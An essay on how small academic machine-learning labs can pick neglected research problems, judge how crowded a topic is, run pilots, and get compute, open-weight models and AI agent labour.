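The standard may be partly a rumour. As a student, Xue Tianfan, who signed the initiative, heard that a leading North American university usually required three papers at top conferences, and he worked towards that number. He later learned that his supervisor had no such rule and cared more about whether his research fitted the group. Structural biologists were similarly unsure how others would judge them, and they overestimated the harm of being scooped.

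Hou's report is a set of individual stories, mostly about admission to Chinese graduate schools, so it can't show how much weak research the pressure produces. It does show why a student might choose a two-month project over a deeper one, or split one study into several papers, which conference rules against thin slicing are meant to prevent. A misleading publication list can do a lot of harm to a small lab that admits one student a year, and asking Han's questions about what a paper did and why would take the lab an hour.

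### Rivalry, growth and AI-written text

AI-written text can't have started most of these trends. Lipton and Steinhardt were writing four years before ChatGPT, and computer-science papers were already becoming more alike in 2015. Bekkerman and colleagues found that 796 of 14,484 common words became significantly more frequent after 2022, with the largest changes in computer science. But they found few corresponding abrupt changes in papers' overall vocabulary, structure or topics.

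The number of computer science papers was already rising and grew faster after 2022, which the team associates with language models. Their data end in 2025, so they would not capture most of the effect of recent AI agents. In September 2026, the submission numbers for the next ICLR passed 60,000, more than all the conference's earlier submissions combined. Xue told Hou that having a few publications used to show at least basic competence, but that people can now publish with AI's help without understanding a subject well. So far, AI seems to have increased the number of papers, and weakened them as evidence of ability, more than it has changed the average paper's content.

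The field's growth explains much of the rest. A larger field has busier reviewers and more papers than anyone can read, even if no two groups are working on the same result. Rivalry better explains why a lab would omit an ablation to publish a week sooner, or why a student would rush a paper before an application deadline. To separate the effects of growth and rivalry, researchers could compare groups that need to publish first with similar groups that don't, as Hill and Stein did with publicly funded consortia. Without such a comparison in machine learning, claims that competition has damaged the field's papers rest mostly on plausible arguments about incentives.

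### The case for crowded topics

Crowding also has benefits. Important problems are worth more than one attempt, and a popular method has many users who will notice if it doesn't work. Suppose each group has an independent 20% chance of solving a problem. The first group adds 20 percentage points to the chance that somebody solves it, the fifth adds about 8 and the tenth about 3. If the problem is worth 10, the tenth group still adds about 0.27 in expected value. Its work is wasteful only if it could have added more elsewhere, for example by working alone on a problem worth more than about 1.3 with the same chance of success.

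Later groups can also check what earlier ones reported. Tests with the tuned LSTM showed that years of reported improvements were doubtful, and other researchers worked out which parts of AlexNet were unnecessary. Lipton and Steinhardt agree that the field corrects itself, but they attribute this to people continuing to argue about standards. Karl and colleagues add that re-running old methods earns little credit, since proposing a new method gives a researcher a much better chance of publication.

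The case for having many groups test the same idea is much weaker if they publish only their successes. Suppose ten groups test a method that doesn't work, and each has a 5% chance of getting a good result by luck. The chance that at least one group will see an improvement is about 40%. If all ten publish, readers can compare the one success with nine failures and will probably dismiss it. If only the successful group publishes, nobody outside the other nine labs knows that they tried, and a false result is more likely to appear than if a single group had tested the method.

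## Finding problems that larger groups leave alone

When ten groups test the same idea, the field may benefit, but a small lab among them will usually get little credit. It would do better with a worthwhile problem that few others are working on. Such problems are hard to find because every group is looking for them, and many neglected problems have answers that nobody needs. A lab can search in five steps. It lists what it has that its rivals lack, generates candidate problems, measures how crowded each one is, works out why others have left the uncrowded ones alone, and runs a short pilot before it commits a student.

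### Step 1: list what rivals lack

A small lab can judge each of its advantages by how long a large group would need to match it. A company can put more GPUs on a project in a day, and a professor with thirty students can move three of them to a new topic next week. Neither can quickly get five years of hospital records, because the hospital has to agree, an ethics board has to approve the study and someone has to learn what the records mean. A partnership with a hospital, a fishery or an ambulance service may protect a lab from competition for a year or more.

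A student who speaks a language that few machine-learning researchers know can spot errors that other researchers would miss. Companies keep adding languages to their models, which makes it harder to build a better model for any one language but gives such a student more to check. Mathematical skill can replace compute, since a proof needs no GPUs and a good derivation can make a compute-heavy step unnecessary. This skill gives a small lab less of an advantage than it did a year ago, because AI models now solve many open problems in mathematics.

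A tenured professor can spend five years on a problem, but a doctoral student usually needs to publish sooner. University researchers can also publish papers about a company's mistakes without its lawyers' approval, as long as their lab doesn't rely on that company for money, GPUs or access to a model.

### Step 2: generate candidates

*Choose Your Weapon* (Togelius and Yannakakis, 2023) describes thirteen strategies for academics who can't match the companies' compute. Togelius and Yannakakis, both professors who apply AI to video games, don't rank the strategies and express doubts about nearly all of them.

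Four of the strategies change a researcher's circumstances but don't lead to a neglected problem. One is to give up on influential work and publish on minor questions, which suits people with permanent jobs and no interest in promotion. Another is to try large experiments anyway. Togelius and Yannakakis point to a program that learned to make a diamond pickaxe in the game Minecraft after nine days of training on 720 GPUs. That experiment cost a few hundred thousand dollars, and most experiments fail the first time. Large projects also need many people to work on one paper, while each doctoral student needs first-author papers of their own. Companies' training runs have grown since 2023, so trying large experiments is now worse advice.

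The other two are to found a company and to collaborate with or join one. A start-up can provide data from real customers, but investors expect a product within a couple of years, so most start-ups do little research. Togelius and Yannakakis publish many more papers with their university teams than with the company they co-founded. Collaborators get compute and data, but the company may not let them publish everything.

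Five strategies make the research less expensive:

| Strategy | Doubts in 2023 | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Test ideas on toy problems | Less attention and perhaps less funding; language is hard to scale down | Small language models have become quick to train on a few GPUs |
| Fine-tune models that others have released | Works poorly if the new task is far from the original training | The models are much better, but thousands of developers do the same |
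| Analyse released models | Doesn't directly produce new capabilities | Several companies now have teams for this |
| Use reinforcement learning, which needs no large data set | Exploration takes a lot of compute, and researchers must often rerun long experiments with different rewards | Companies now use it to train their language models |
| Build small models | A small model can only do so much | Companies train small models on trillions of tokens |

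The table's last row is probably the most outdated. A lab can still build a small model for one device or one task, but it can no longer expect to build the best general model of a given size. Analysis has held up better, especially the work of repeatedly finding ways to break the models, which Togelius and Yannakakis compare to being a gadfly. Companies have less reason to publish such work about their own products.

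The remaining four strategies involve finding questions that companies ignore. A lab can work in a specialised field, as Togelius and Yannakakis do with games. Experts in other departments often have suitable problems. One of the two professors began planning a joint project after running into an anthropologist and a chemist in a corridor. But the results may not matter outside the field, and top conferences may not accept them.

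A riskier strategy is to choose a problem that almost nobody thinks is important yet. About fifteen years before their article, Togelius and Yannakakis helped start research on programs that generate game levels automatically. Researchers in reinforcement learning later used such programs to train systems on more varied tasks. The work can be lonely, and a lab can't know in advance whether anyone will care about it.

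Academics can also try ideas that seem unlikely to work. Togelius and Yannakakis argue that failure does less harm to a university than to a company, and note that deep learning came from people who kept working on neural networks despite good theoretical arguments against them. But a student whose project of this kind fails may have nothing to publish, so the lab needs a way to tell early whether it is failing.

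The last strategy is to do research that would embarrass a company. Togelius helped build a writing assistant that suggests text in the style of Chuck Tingle, an author of absurd erotic satire, to show that ordinary assistants push everyone towards one supposedly neutral English. He and Yannakakis doubt that Amazon or Google would have let its researchers publish it. They add that they don't recommend unethical research, and a lab would still need approval for anything involving people.

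A lab can generate candidate problems by pairing each strategy with each advantage on its list from the first step. Six advantages and nine strategies give 54 pairs. Most will make no sense, but a dozen plausible candidates would be plenty.

### Step 3: measure crowding

In about two days, a student can measure how crowded a topic is. The student searches arXiv for the topic's main terms, adds papers that cite its best-known work, and counts the relevant preprints from the past twelve months. Counting the distinct last authors gives the number of groups, and comparing the number of preprints with the previous year's gives the growth rate. The student also notes how soon the first follow-ups to a few important papers appeared. If follow-ups usually appear within two months and the lab needs nine months to produce one, other groups will probably take the obvious next steps first.

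The number of papers on a topic is less informative than the number of close papers, those that would have left the lab with little new to report. If close papers appear at random but at a steady rate, then:

chance that nobody publishes first = e^(−close papers per month × months needed)

If a close paper appears every four months on average, the chance that none appears during a nine-month project is e^(−2.25), or about 11%. A lab that finds no close papers may still have competitors, so it can add one to the count for work it doesn't know about. Unlike the race model, this estimate needs no guess about how many rivals there are or how fast they work.

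A search of papers and preprints will usually underestimate the competition on a growing topic. A preprint that appears today describes a project that began months ago, and companies may never publish theirs. A small lab can find some projects a little earlier by searching ICLR submissions, which the conference posts online during review.

### Step 4: ask why the problem is empty

A topic nobody is working on is promising only if other groups would have had trouble noticing it. Suppose there are 100 problems and 20 are worth solving. If everyone can see them, larger groups might take 15 of the good ones and 10 of the others, leaving 75 problems, of which only five, or 7%, are worth solving. If only people who work with a hospital can see them, larger groups might take just one good problem and one other, leaving 98, of which 19, or 19%, are worth solving. A small lab choosing from those 98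 would still have to reject most of them, but each would be nearly three times as likely to be worth solving as one of the 75.

When others haven't noticed a problem, someone outside machine learning usually wants the answer. The lab can ask that person what they would do differently with the answer, and if they can't say, the problem may not be worth solving. A problem is unrewarded if machine-learning researchers know about it but say that no conference would accept the work. A professor with tenure can take on such a problem, perhaps for a journal in another field, but it could be a poor choice for a student who needs papers.

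A problem that others have tried and found too hard can look like one nobody has noticed, because researchers rarely publish their failures. Emailing five or ten researchers who might have tried it will often reveal more than another literature search. Some will not reply, and some may not want to help a competitor, but many like explaining why something didn't work.

The problem may also have been solved already. In December 2025, two AI enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, used GPT-5.2 on a problem by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős that a website listed as open. Barreto announced a solution on Christmas morning. A few hours later another user found that Erdős had settled the question himself in 1977, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

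### Step 5: run a pilot with a stopping rule

A pilot is a small version of the project that tests the assumption most likely to be wrong. Before starting, the lab writes down how long the pilot will last and what result would justify continuing.

Suppose a full project takes nine months and 30% of ideas work. Without pilots, the lab needs an average of 30 months of work per success. Suppose instead that the first month is a pilot, which 90% of good ideas pass and 30% of bad ones. The lab then continues with 48% of its ideas, of which 56% work, and needs about 18 months per success. Even this imperfect pilot saves about 12 months per success, mainly because it ends most of the bad projects eight months earlier.

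Students find it hard to stop after a month of work, and there is always one more setting to try. If every idea that fails its pilot gets a second one with the same chance of passing, 51% of the bad ideas will pass one of the two, and the share of continued projects that work falls from 56% to 45%. A rule written beforehand makes it easier to refuse the second attempt. The lab can rerun the pilot if it finds a bug, because the first run didn't test the idea.

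### Three invented candidates

Imagine a lab in Wales with a professor, three students and four A100s. It has an agreement with an ambulance service to study recorded emergency calls, and one student speaks Welsh. The lab is considering three projects, each of which would take nine months:

- **Fine-tuning:** choose automatically which parts of a language model to update, so that fine-tuning costs less.
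- **Backwards text:** train a small language model on reversed text for the first tenth of its training, in the hope that it will learn faster.
- **Emergency calls:** find out where speech recognition fails when callers switch between Welsh and English.

Rivals already have everything they need for the first step of the fine-tuning project. Any group willing to risk failure could start the backwards-text project tomorrow. A rival to the emergency-calls project might need a year to find a Welsh speaker and reach an agreement with an ambulance service.

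The candidates come from different strategies in the second step. Fine-tuning reuses released models, backwards text shouldn't work, and the emergency calls combine a specialised field with looking for faults in companies' products. The third step gives these figures:

| | Fine-tuning | Backwards text | Emergency calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprints in the past year | 84 | 3 | 5 |
| Groups | 61 | 3 | 2 |
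| Preprints in the year before | 42 | 3 | 4 |
| Usual delay before a follow-up | 7 weeks | none yet | 11 months |
| Close papers in two years | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Chance that nobody publishes first | 1% | 47% | 69% |

The last row adds one to each count of close papers. For fine-tuning, the count becomes twelve in 24 months, or 4.5 over the length of the project.

A sensible lab would drop fine-tuning here, after two days' work. Suppose it carries on because a student likes the idea. The fourth step adds little, because other groups already work on the topic. The lab then runs a pilot, planning to stop unless its method cuts the cost of fine-tuning by at least 10% without lowering the score. The method meets that target with a 12% cut, but in the third week another group posts a preprint that achieves 20%. The lab could have told from the count, before running the pilot, that a working idea wouldn't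 be enough.

Backwards text looks much better until the fourth step, when the professor emails five researchers. Two reply that they tried something similar, and that the gain disappeared when they tuned the ordinary method properly. Their replies aren't conclusive, so the lab designs the pilot to test whether the same thing happens. It will train models with 300 million parameters using both methods at four learning rates (how much the model changes at each training step), with five runs for each combination. The 40 runs will take ten days. The lab will stop unless the difference in average error, with each method at its best learning rate, is more than twice its standard error.

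At the usual learning rate, the average error is 3.10 for ordinary text and 3.07 with reversed text. The runs vary by about 0.01, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.006, and the gain looks convincing. But at each method's best learning rate, the errors are 3.065 and 3.060, which differ by less than one standard error, so the lab stops. If it had tested only the usual learning rate, it might have spent eight more months on the idea or published a false result.

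With an answer to the third problem, the ambulance service could send the calls most likely to contain errors to a human transcriber. Few researchers work on the problem because few can get the recordings. For the pilot, the Welsh-speaking student checks 100 calls in which the caller switches language and 100 entirely in English. The lab will stop unless the recogniser's error rate on addresses is clearly more than five percentage points higher in the mixed calls. The recogniser gets the address wrong in 31 of the mixed calls and 12 of the English ones, a difference of 19 points with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 30.

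The lab should choose the emergency calls, though the project could still fail. The ambulance service might refuse to let the lab publish examples, or reviewers at a top conference might think the subject too narrow. The lab can check the first risk by reading its agreement before the pilot, and the second by asking which speech or medical journals would take the paper.

### Small academic teams with influential results

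Direct preference optimization, which three doctoral students and three professors at Stanford introduced in 2023, made it much simpler to train language models on people's preferences. The usual approach was to train a second model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers the second model scored highly. The team showed mathematically that it could skip the second model and train the language model directly on the pairs of answers.

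Its largest experiments used a model with 6 billion parameters. By the rule for estimating training compute, one pass over 100 million tokens at that size takes about two hours on four A100s, or a little under three with the fixed reference copy that the method also needs. The full project would have taken many such runs, but a small lab could have done quite a few of them.

Two doctoral students and three professors at Stanford and the University at Buffalo developed FlashAttention in 2022. Language models compare every token in a text with every other, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of comparisons. Many researchers had tried to save time by skipping some comparisons. The FlashAttention team kept them all but processed them in blocks small enough to stay in the GPU's fastest memory, avoiding slow transfers to and from main memory. On eight A100 GPUs, the team trained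 the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, in 2.7 days, compared with 9.5 days using a popular software library.

Both teams worked on crowded topics. A lab that counted only the preprints on efficient attention in 2021 would have chosen another topic, although few other groups were focusing on memory transfers. A lab with an unusual approach to a popular problem may have few real rivals, which is a good reason to count the papers that take a similar approach and not just those on the same topic.

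These examples are weak evidence of a small lab's chances. The author lists were short, but most of the authors were at one of the best-known universities in the field, and some of the professors ran large groups. The examples are also famous because they succeeded. If 2,000 small teams each have a 0.5% chance of a result like this, about ten will get one, and anyone who collects success stories will see those teams and not the rest.

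### Whether small teams do more original work

Wu, Wang and Evans (2017) make a more systematic argument for small teams in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*. They analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. According to *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019), the version that *Nature* published in 2019 covered 65 million works and counted teams of three or fewer as small.

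Wu and his co-authors wanted to distinguish work that replaces earlier ideas from work that builds on them. Their disruption index starts from the later papers that cite a paper or its references:

disruption = (A − B) ÷ (A + B + C)

A is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and C is the number that cite only the references. The index runs from −1, when every later paper cites both, to 1, when every later paper cites the paper but none of its references. If A is 60, B is 40 and C is 100, the index is (60 − 40) ÷ (60 + 40 + 100), or 0.1.

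By this measure, disruption fell steadily as teams grew. People working alone were about as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the most-cited 5%, but their papers were 72% more likely to be in the most disruptive 5%. When Wu and colleagues compared papers that the same person had written in teams of different sizes, and adjusted for subject, nearly two-thirds of the effect remained. The pattern held in 90% of disciplines but not in computer science, perhaps because the data on papers included only journal articles.

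Huang and Xie (2026) argue in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* that the index penalises long reference lists, which larger teams tend to write. Suppose the example paper had cited more earlier papers on the same subject. Perhaps 20 of the 60 papers in A would then also cite one of those references and move to B, and C might rise to 200. The index would fall to −20 ÷ 300, or about −0.07, although the paper's contribution hadn't changed.

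Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their lists were as short as those of single authors. Disruption then rose with team size. They also proposed a new index, which applies the formula to one reference at a time and averages the results. The average score on this index rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. They also tested the index on papers with Test of Time awards, which computer-science conferences give to older papers that proved influential. When an award winner was compared with an ordinary paper, the new index scored the winner higher 94% of the time. The original index did so 55% of the time, hardly better than chance.

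Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied within weeks in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, pointing out that a reference with fewer than half as many citations as the paper itself can't produce a negative score in the new index. Suppose a paper has 1,000 citations and one of its references has 100, all from papers that cite both. The pair scores (900 − 100) ÷ 1,000, or 0.8, even though nothing suggests that the newer paper replaced the reference. Most papers have many little-cited references, which pull the average up. The original index classifies 107 Nobel Prize papers as building on earlier work, and the new one classifies 106 of them as disruptive.

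The same formula gives a high score to almost any paper cited far more often than the papers it references, so the new index may identify award winners partly by measuring how often people cite them. That would weaken Huang and Xie's best evidence for the index. But Lin and colleagues' results only partly support the original finding. Among papers with equally long reference lists, they found that teams were more likely than single authors to produce work that strongly builds on earlier ideas. They didn't show that those teams were less likely to produce highly disruptive work, which is the result that would matter more to a lab that hopes to be original.

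The dispute leaves little reason to assume that a small lab has more original ideas. Both sides also measure team size by counting the names on a paper, which is a poor guide to the size of the lab. A simpler result from Wu and colleagues may be more useful because it doesn't depend on either index. They found that small teams cited older and less popular work, while large teams concentrated on recent successes. Old papers with few citations may therefore be a good place to look for problems, though this result also comes largely from fields that publish in journals.

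### How long a niche lasts

A neglected problem can stay free of competition for years if nobody gains much by working on it. The Erdős problems show how quickly that can change once attempts take much less effort. The mathematician Thomas Bloom began listing them on a website in 2023. In January 2026, Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 to solve one for which nobody could find an earlier solution. Quanta Magazine reports that hobbyists and undergraduates using public models produced most of the new results over the next few months, which surprised Bloom.

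The hobbyists led for less than five months before the companies caught up. In January a team led by Google DeepMind ran a model on 700 of the problems, solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. In May another DeepMind team solved nine out of 353 for a few hundred dollars per problem, and OpenAI disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures. Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician who had solved a few dozen of the problems himself, has stopped trying to solve them.

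On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems from across mathematics. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). The average result took about as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro (OpenAI, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). Complete computer-checkable proofs accompanied 42%. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

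Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the compute for each result cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost about the same, the whole sweep cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per problem with a result. Even $11,000 is much less than the cost of a doctoral student for a year. At these prices a company can try to solve a problem without finding it particularly interesting, so a lab can no longer count on being the only one to try.

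The model produced results on only about 9% of the problems, but a company can try the rest again whenever it has a better model. If it did so every three months and solved 9% of the remaining problems each time, a problem would have a 47% chance of still being unsolved after two years. Those odds are already poor for a doctoral project, and later models will probably solve more than 9%.

Sweeps work best on problems that someone has stated precisely, collected in a list and made easy to check. Bloom's website did much of this for the Erdős problems, and companies began to use it as a benchmark. Many machine-learning problems are similar. If a lab wants to raise the score on a public benchmark using public code, a company can have agents try hundreds of variations. Each variation needs a training run, so the sweep costs more than it would in mathematics, but the company can afford it much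 more easily than the lab can.

Mathematical skill is the most vulnerable item on the lab's list. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked for many years to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that certain problems are hard to solve even approximately. OpenAI's release included a proof. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, writes in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) that everyone who cares about crisply stated problems is now in the same position. Being willing to think about one such problem for ten years also helps less now, but patience still helps with a study that has to follow patients for that long.

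People are still needed to understand the results, at least for now. Moshkovitz found the proof so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help. She imagines a future that is very good for mathematicians who have creative ideas, with AI checking the ideas and carrying them out. Mathematicians substantially improved OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős conjecture within weeks, and four of them used related techniques to disprove a version of another conjecture. A small lab could do similar work on AI-written results in machine learning, but it should expect competition, since everyone can download the same papers on the same day.

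Access to people and private data is a much safer advantage. An AI model could probably write the code for the Welsh lab's project in an afternoon, but it couldn't study recordings that the ambulance service hadn't shared. Freedom to criticise is also fairly safe, because companies have weak incentives to search their own products for faults and publish everything they find. The Welsh lab could still lose its advantage if the ambulance service signed an agreement with a company or a larger university, so it should repeat the count of close papers every few months while the project runs and ask the ambulance service who else has been in touch.

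## Getting the compute, models and labour a small lab lacks

The invented Welsh lab could run its pilot on its own four A100s. Training a recogniser for callers who mix Welsh and English might then require several times as many GPUs for a few months. Few small labs can buy that much hardware for one project, but many can borrow it free from a public facility or a company. They have to wait for access, and sometimes have to adjust the project to suit the lender.

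### National computing facilities

In the United States, the main public source of compute is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). The National Science Foundation launched it as a pilot in January 2024 to give researchers time on public supercomputers, and credits and software from companies. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but GovExec (2026) reports that the foundation is making it permanent. In September the foundation awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) lists the centre's tasks as running a national portal, supporting users and coordinating the organisations that provide computing time. The list doesn't include buying GPUs, so the centre may make existing GPUs easier to use without adding many.

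*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) explains how to apply. A lab writes a proposal of up to three pages, and at least two reviewers read it. A committee then matches successful proposals to machines and may grant less than the lab requested. Applicants hear back within three months, and getting started on the machine takes another one to three weeks. The lab must use its allocation within a year and publish the results openly.

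A common mistake is to request GPU time without showing how the amount was calculated from the planned experiments. For a language model, the rule of six operations per parameter per token gives most of that calculation. Reviewers also want evidence that the team has worked at a similar scale, which is hard to provide if the lab has never had the hardware. NAIRR's newer start-up route helps by giving a lab up to three months on one system to test its code, after a review of no more than two weeks.

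Britain's equivalent is the AI Research Resource. Its entry route, Gateway, offers each project up to 10,000 GPU-hours, with access about a month after applying, according to *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, which the public research funder UKRI updated in October 2026. Isambard-AI's Nvidia chips have about three times the peak speed of an A100. At 40% of peak, the full allocation would equal about 11 months on the lab's four A100s, enough for thirteen training runs of a 3-billion-parameter model on 60 billion tokens.

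The European Union's supercomputing body, EuroHPC, offers academics six months of access to its machines. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) promises access within a month of each cut-off date. In 2026 the cut-offs were mostly two months apart, so a lab that just misses one may wait about three months. In *EuroHPC Compute Grant*, vantuan5644, a member of one successful team, reports an award of 60,000 node-hours on the MeluXina supercomputer. A node there is a machine with four A100s, so the award equals almost seven years of the small lab's own hardware. To use it all in six months, the team would have to keep about 55 GPUs busy day and night.

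| Route | Allocation | Wait | Time to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, research | Depends on the request and what is free | Up to 3 months, plus 1–3 weeks | 12 months |
| NAIRR, start-up | Tests on one system | Up to 2 weeks for review | 3 months |
| UK, Gateway | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours | About 1 month | 3 months |
| UK, Innovator (last round closed January 2026) | 50,000–150,000 GPU-hours | Depends on the round | 6 months |
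| EuroHPC, science | Depends on the system | Up to 1 month after a cut-off | 6 months |

While a lab waits for compute, another group may publish first. If a close paper appears every four months on average, adding three and a half months to a nine-month project lowers the lab's chance of publishing before any such paper from 11% to about 4%. The chance falls less if the lab can make progress on its own GPUs in the meantime. In Europe, companies wait much less. LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories* lists a route for small AI companies to get up to 50,000 GPU-hours, with approval in four working days.

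A good application can still fail. UKRI sorts Gateway applications into three tiers and, when there isn't enough computing time, chooses partly by lottery, with priority for first-time users. Applicants to the larger Innovator route each review about five rival proposals and are rejected automatically if they miss the deadline, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*. That call offered 2 million GPU-hours, enough for 13 to 40 projects. UKRI can also pause a project's access to make room for urgent national work.

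Public facilities favour some topics over others. UKRI asks Gateway applicants how their project supports government priorities, which include the health service. The Welsh lab could answer that easily, but a lab studying why a training method works would find it harder. NAIRR gives priority to areas such as scientific discovery, interpretability and security, and considers other AI research second.

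If a lab uses up its allocated compute hours before a conference deadline in May, it will have none left when reviewers ask for another experiment in the summer. It should keep some hours back, or design the paper so that its own GPUs can handle the likely requests.

### Company credits and joint projects

Companies usually offer compute for topics that interest them. NVIDIA gives academics up to 30,000 H100-hours, or up to eight workstation GPUs, for projects in fields such as robotics, self-driving vehicles and mobile networks, according to Granted AI's *AI Compute Grants in 2026*. In 2025 Microsoft offered up to $3.5 million in cloud credits through NAIRR for work on drugs, new materials and chip design. AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions* gave teams about six weeks to apply and eight and a half months to do the research. These offers suit labs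 already working on one of the topics, but a lab that changes topic to qualify will probably compete with everyone else who did the same.

Companies can also withdraw these offers within months, so a student can't plan a four-year doctorate around them. In January 2026, Dahan and colleagues listed the cloud services of NVIDIA, Amazon and Google as "on pause" within NAIRR, while Microsoft, IBM and Voltage Park were still taking part. Voltage Park said in *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025) that it was contributing one million H100-hours, a hundred times the largest Gateway award.

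A joint project can give a lab a colleague who knows what the company has already tried, which credits can't. The project often depends on that one person, though, and the lab may lose access if they change jobs. Before starting, the lab should get written agreement on who will be first author and whether it can publish an unflattering result. It should also save its data and trained models somewhere it controls. A lab whose main advantage is its freedom to criticise a company's products has good reason to refuse that company's help altogether.

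### Pooled projects and open models

Universities can also combine their allocations to train a model that none of them could train alone. OpenEuroLLM, a European project to build open language models, received more than 10 million GPU-hours on four supercomputers, according to OpenEuroLLM (2025). That is a thousand times as many as a Gateway award provides. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its parameters, data and training code.

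A small lab benefits most from these projects after they finish. Researchers can test what an ordinary open-weight model does but usually can't see its training data. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases, and none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) names several model families that do come with data and code, including Pythia, OLMo and Marin. With these, a student can search the training data for a benchmark's questions, or change the data and retrain a small version of the model.

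Joining such a project is a bigger commitment. Someone has to clean data, fix crashed runs and attend meetings, and the resulting paper may have dozens of authors. That can suit a professor who wants a say in the model's design, or a student who wants to learn how large training runs work, but it is a poor substitute for the first-author papers a student needs. The student can reasonably compromise by contributing one separable part, such as the evaluation in one language, and publishing it as their own paper.

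Labs could also lend one another idle GPUs. *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (Klosowski, 2026) proposes that the new NAIRR centre test this with a small round of projects. Klosowski founded a venture that works on shared AI infrastructure, so he has an interest in the idea, but he also explains why it might fail. The host pays for electricity and staff time, and will stop taking part if it gets little in return. GPUs are also least likely to be idle just before a conference deadline, when every lab in the field wants them.

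### How far open-weight models trail

Most small labs will get more from open-weight models that companies have released than from any allocation of compute. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each major open-weight model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first scored as high on a combined index. On 3 December 2026, the best closed model scored 368. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

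The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights were released in November. Several earlier flagship models were two to six months behind at release, and Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index.

The lag also depends on the test. Barry puts it at six to seven months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers of open models may tune them to public tests, even unintentionally. A lab should therefore try a model on its own task before relying on the model's published scores.

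A model's size is often a bigger obstacle for a small lab than its lag. Amazon Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, so even compressed to half a byte per parameter it would need 550 gigabytes of memory, far more than four A100s have. The lab would have to borrow a larger machine or use a smaller model, which will probably be further behind.

Downloaded models have two advantages over closed ones. The company can't change or withdraw a copy the lab already has, so other people can repeat the experiment next year. The lab can also run the model without sending data to anyone, which the Welsh ambulance service might require. But companies don't have to release future models for download. Mozilla notes that officials in Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 before deciding against it.

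### AI agents as labour

A lab that can't hire ten more students can now run ten agents, which are AI models that use tools and work through a task for hours with little supervision. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), two researchers at Purdue University, tested how far this goes in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*. They gave ordinary coding agents a topic or a whole field, a collection of papers and some software, but no scientific ideas, and told them to make useful progress and not to stop. A new agent with no memory of the work had to review every result.

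Within a few weeks the agents had produced material for 45 potential papers in optimisation theory and physical science, including 22 complete drafts. Some results had computer-checked proofs. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, and judged most of the work solid and of ordinary importance. They estimated a full review would take months.

The agents ran on one machine, using four subscriptions that together cost $800 a month. Metered use would have cost more than $15,000 for the first four weeks, or nearly $200,000 a year at the same rate. The low price was partly luck, because one company repeatedly reset its usage limits during the experiment. A lab that can't use subscriptions, for privacy reasons or because of its university's rules, would have to pay the metered price. A lab should check whether its grants can cover subscriptions or metered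 use before it plans a project around agents.

Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that agents will make research depend more on money. Two equally able researchers with different budgets will produce different amounts of work, and hiring committees will credit the difference to the researchers. A group with a fixed budget will also be tempted to keep one experienced person and spend the rest on computation. That might work for a few years, but experienced researchers start out as junior ones, so if every group does this, the field will eventually run out of experienced people. They expect falling prices to help, since the cost of a given level of AI ability has dropped five- to tenfold a year on some benchmarks, but a richer group can still buy more of whatever is best at the time.

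Their own backlog suggests that money isn't the only limit. Suppose each lab's agents write 20 drafts a month and each person can properly check one. A professor with three students finishes four papers a month, and a professor with thirty students finishes all 20. If both double their spending on agents, the small lab still finishes four and the large group finishes 31. As long as people have to check the work, agents help large groups most. That would change if agents became reliable reviewers, which Gusev and Bernal Neira expect.

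Nearly all the Purdue results were theoretical, but most machine-learning ideas need training runs, so compute limits how many a small lab can test. A lab with four A100s needs two and a half days for a pilot with ten runs of a 300-million-parameter model, which allows about twelve ideas a month. Agents could suggest and code far more than that in an afternoon, so they are more useful to the lab if they can also work out which experiments are worth running.

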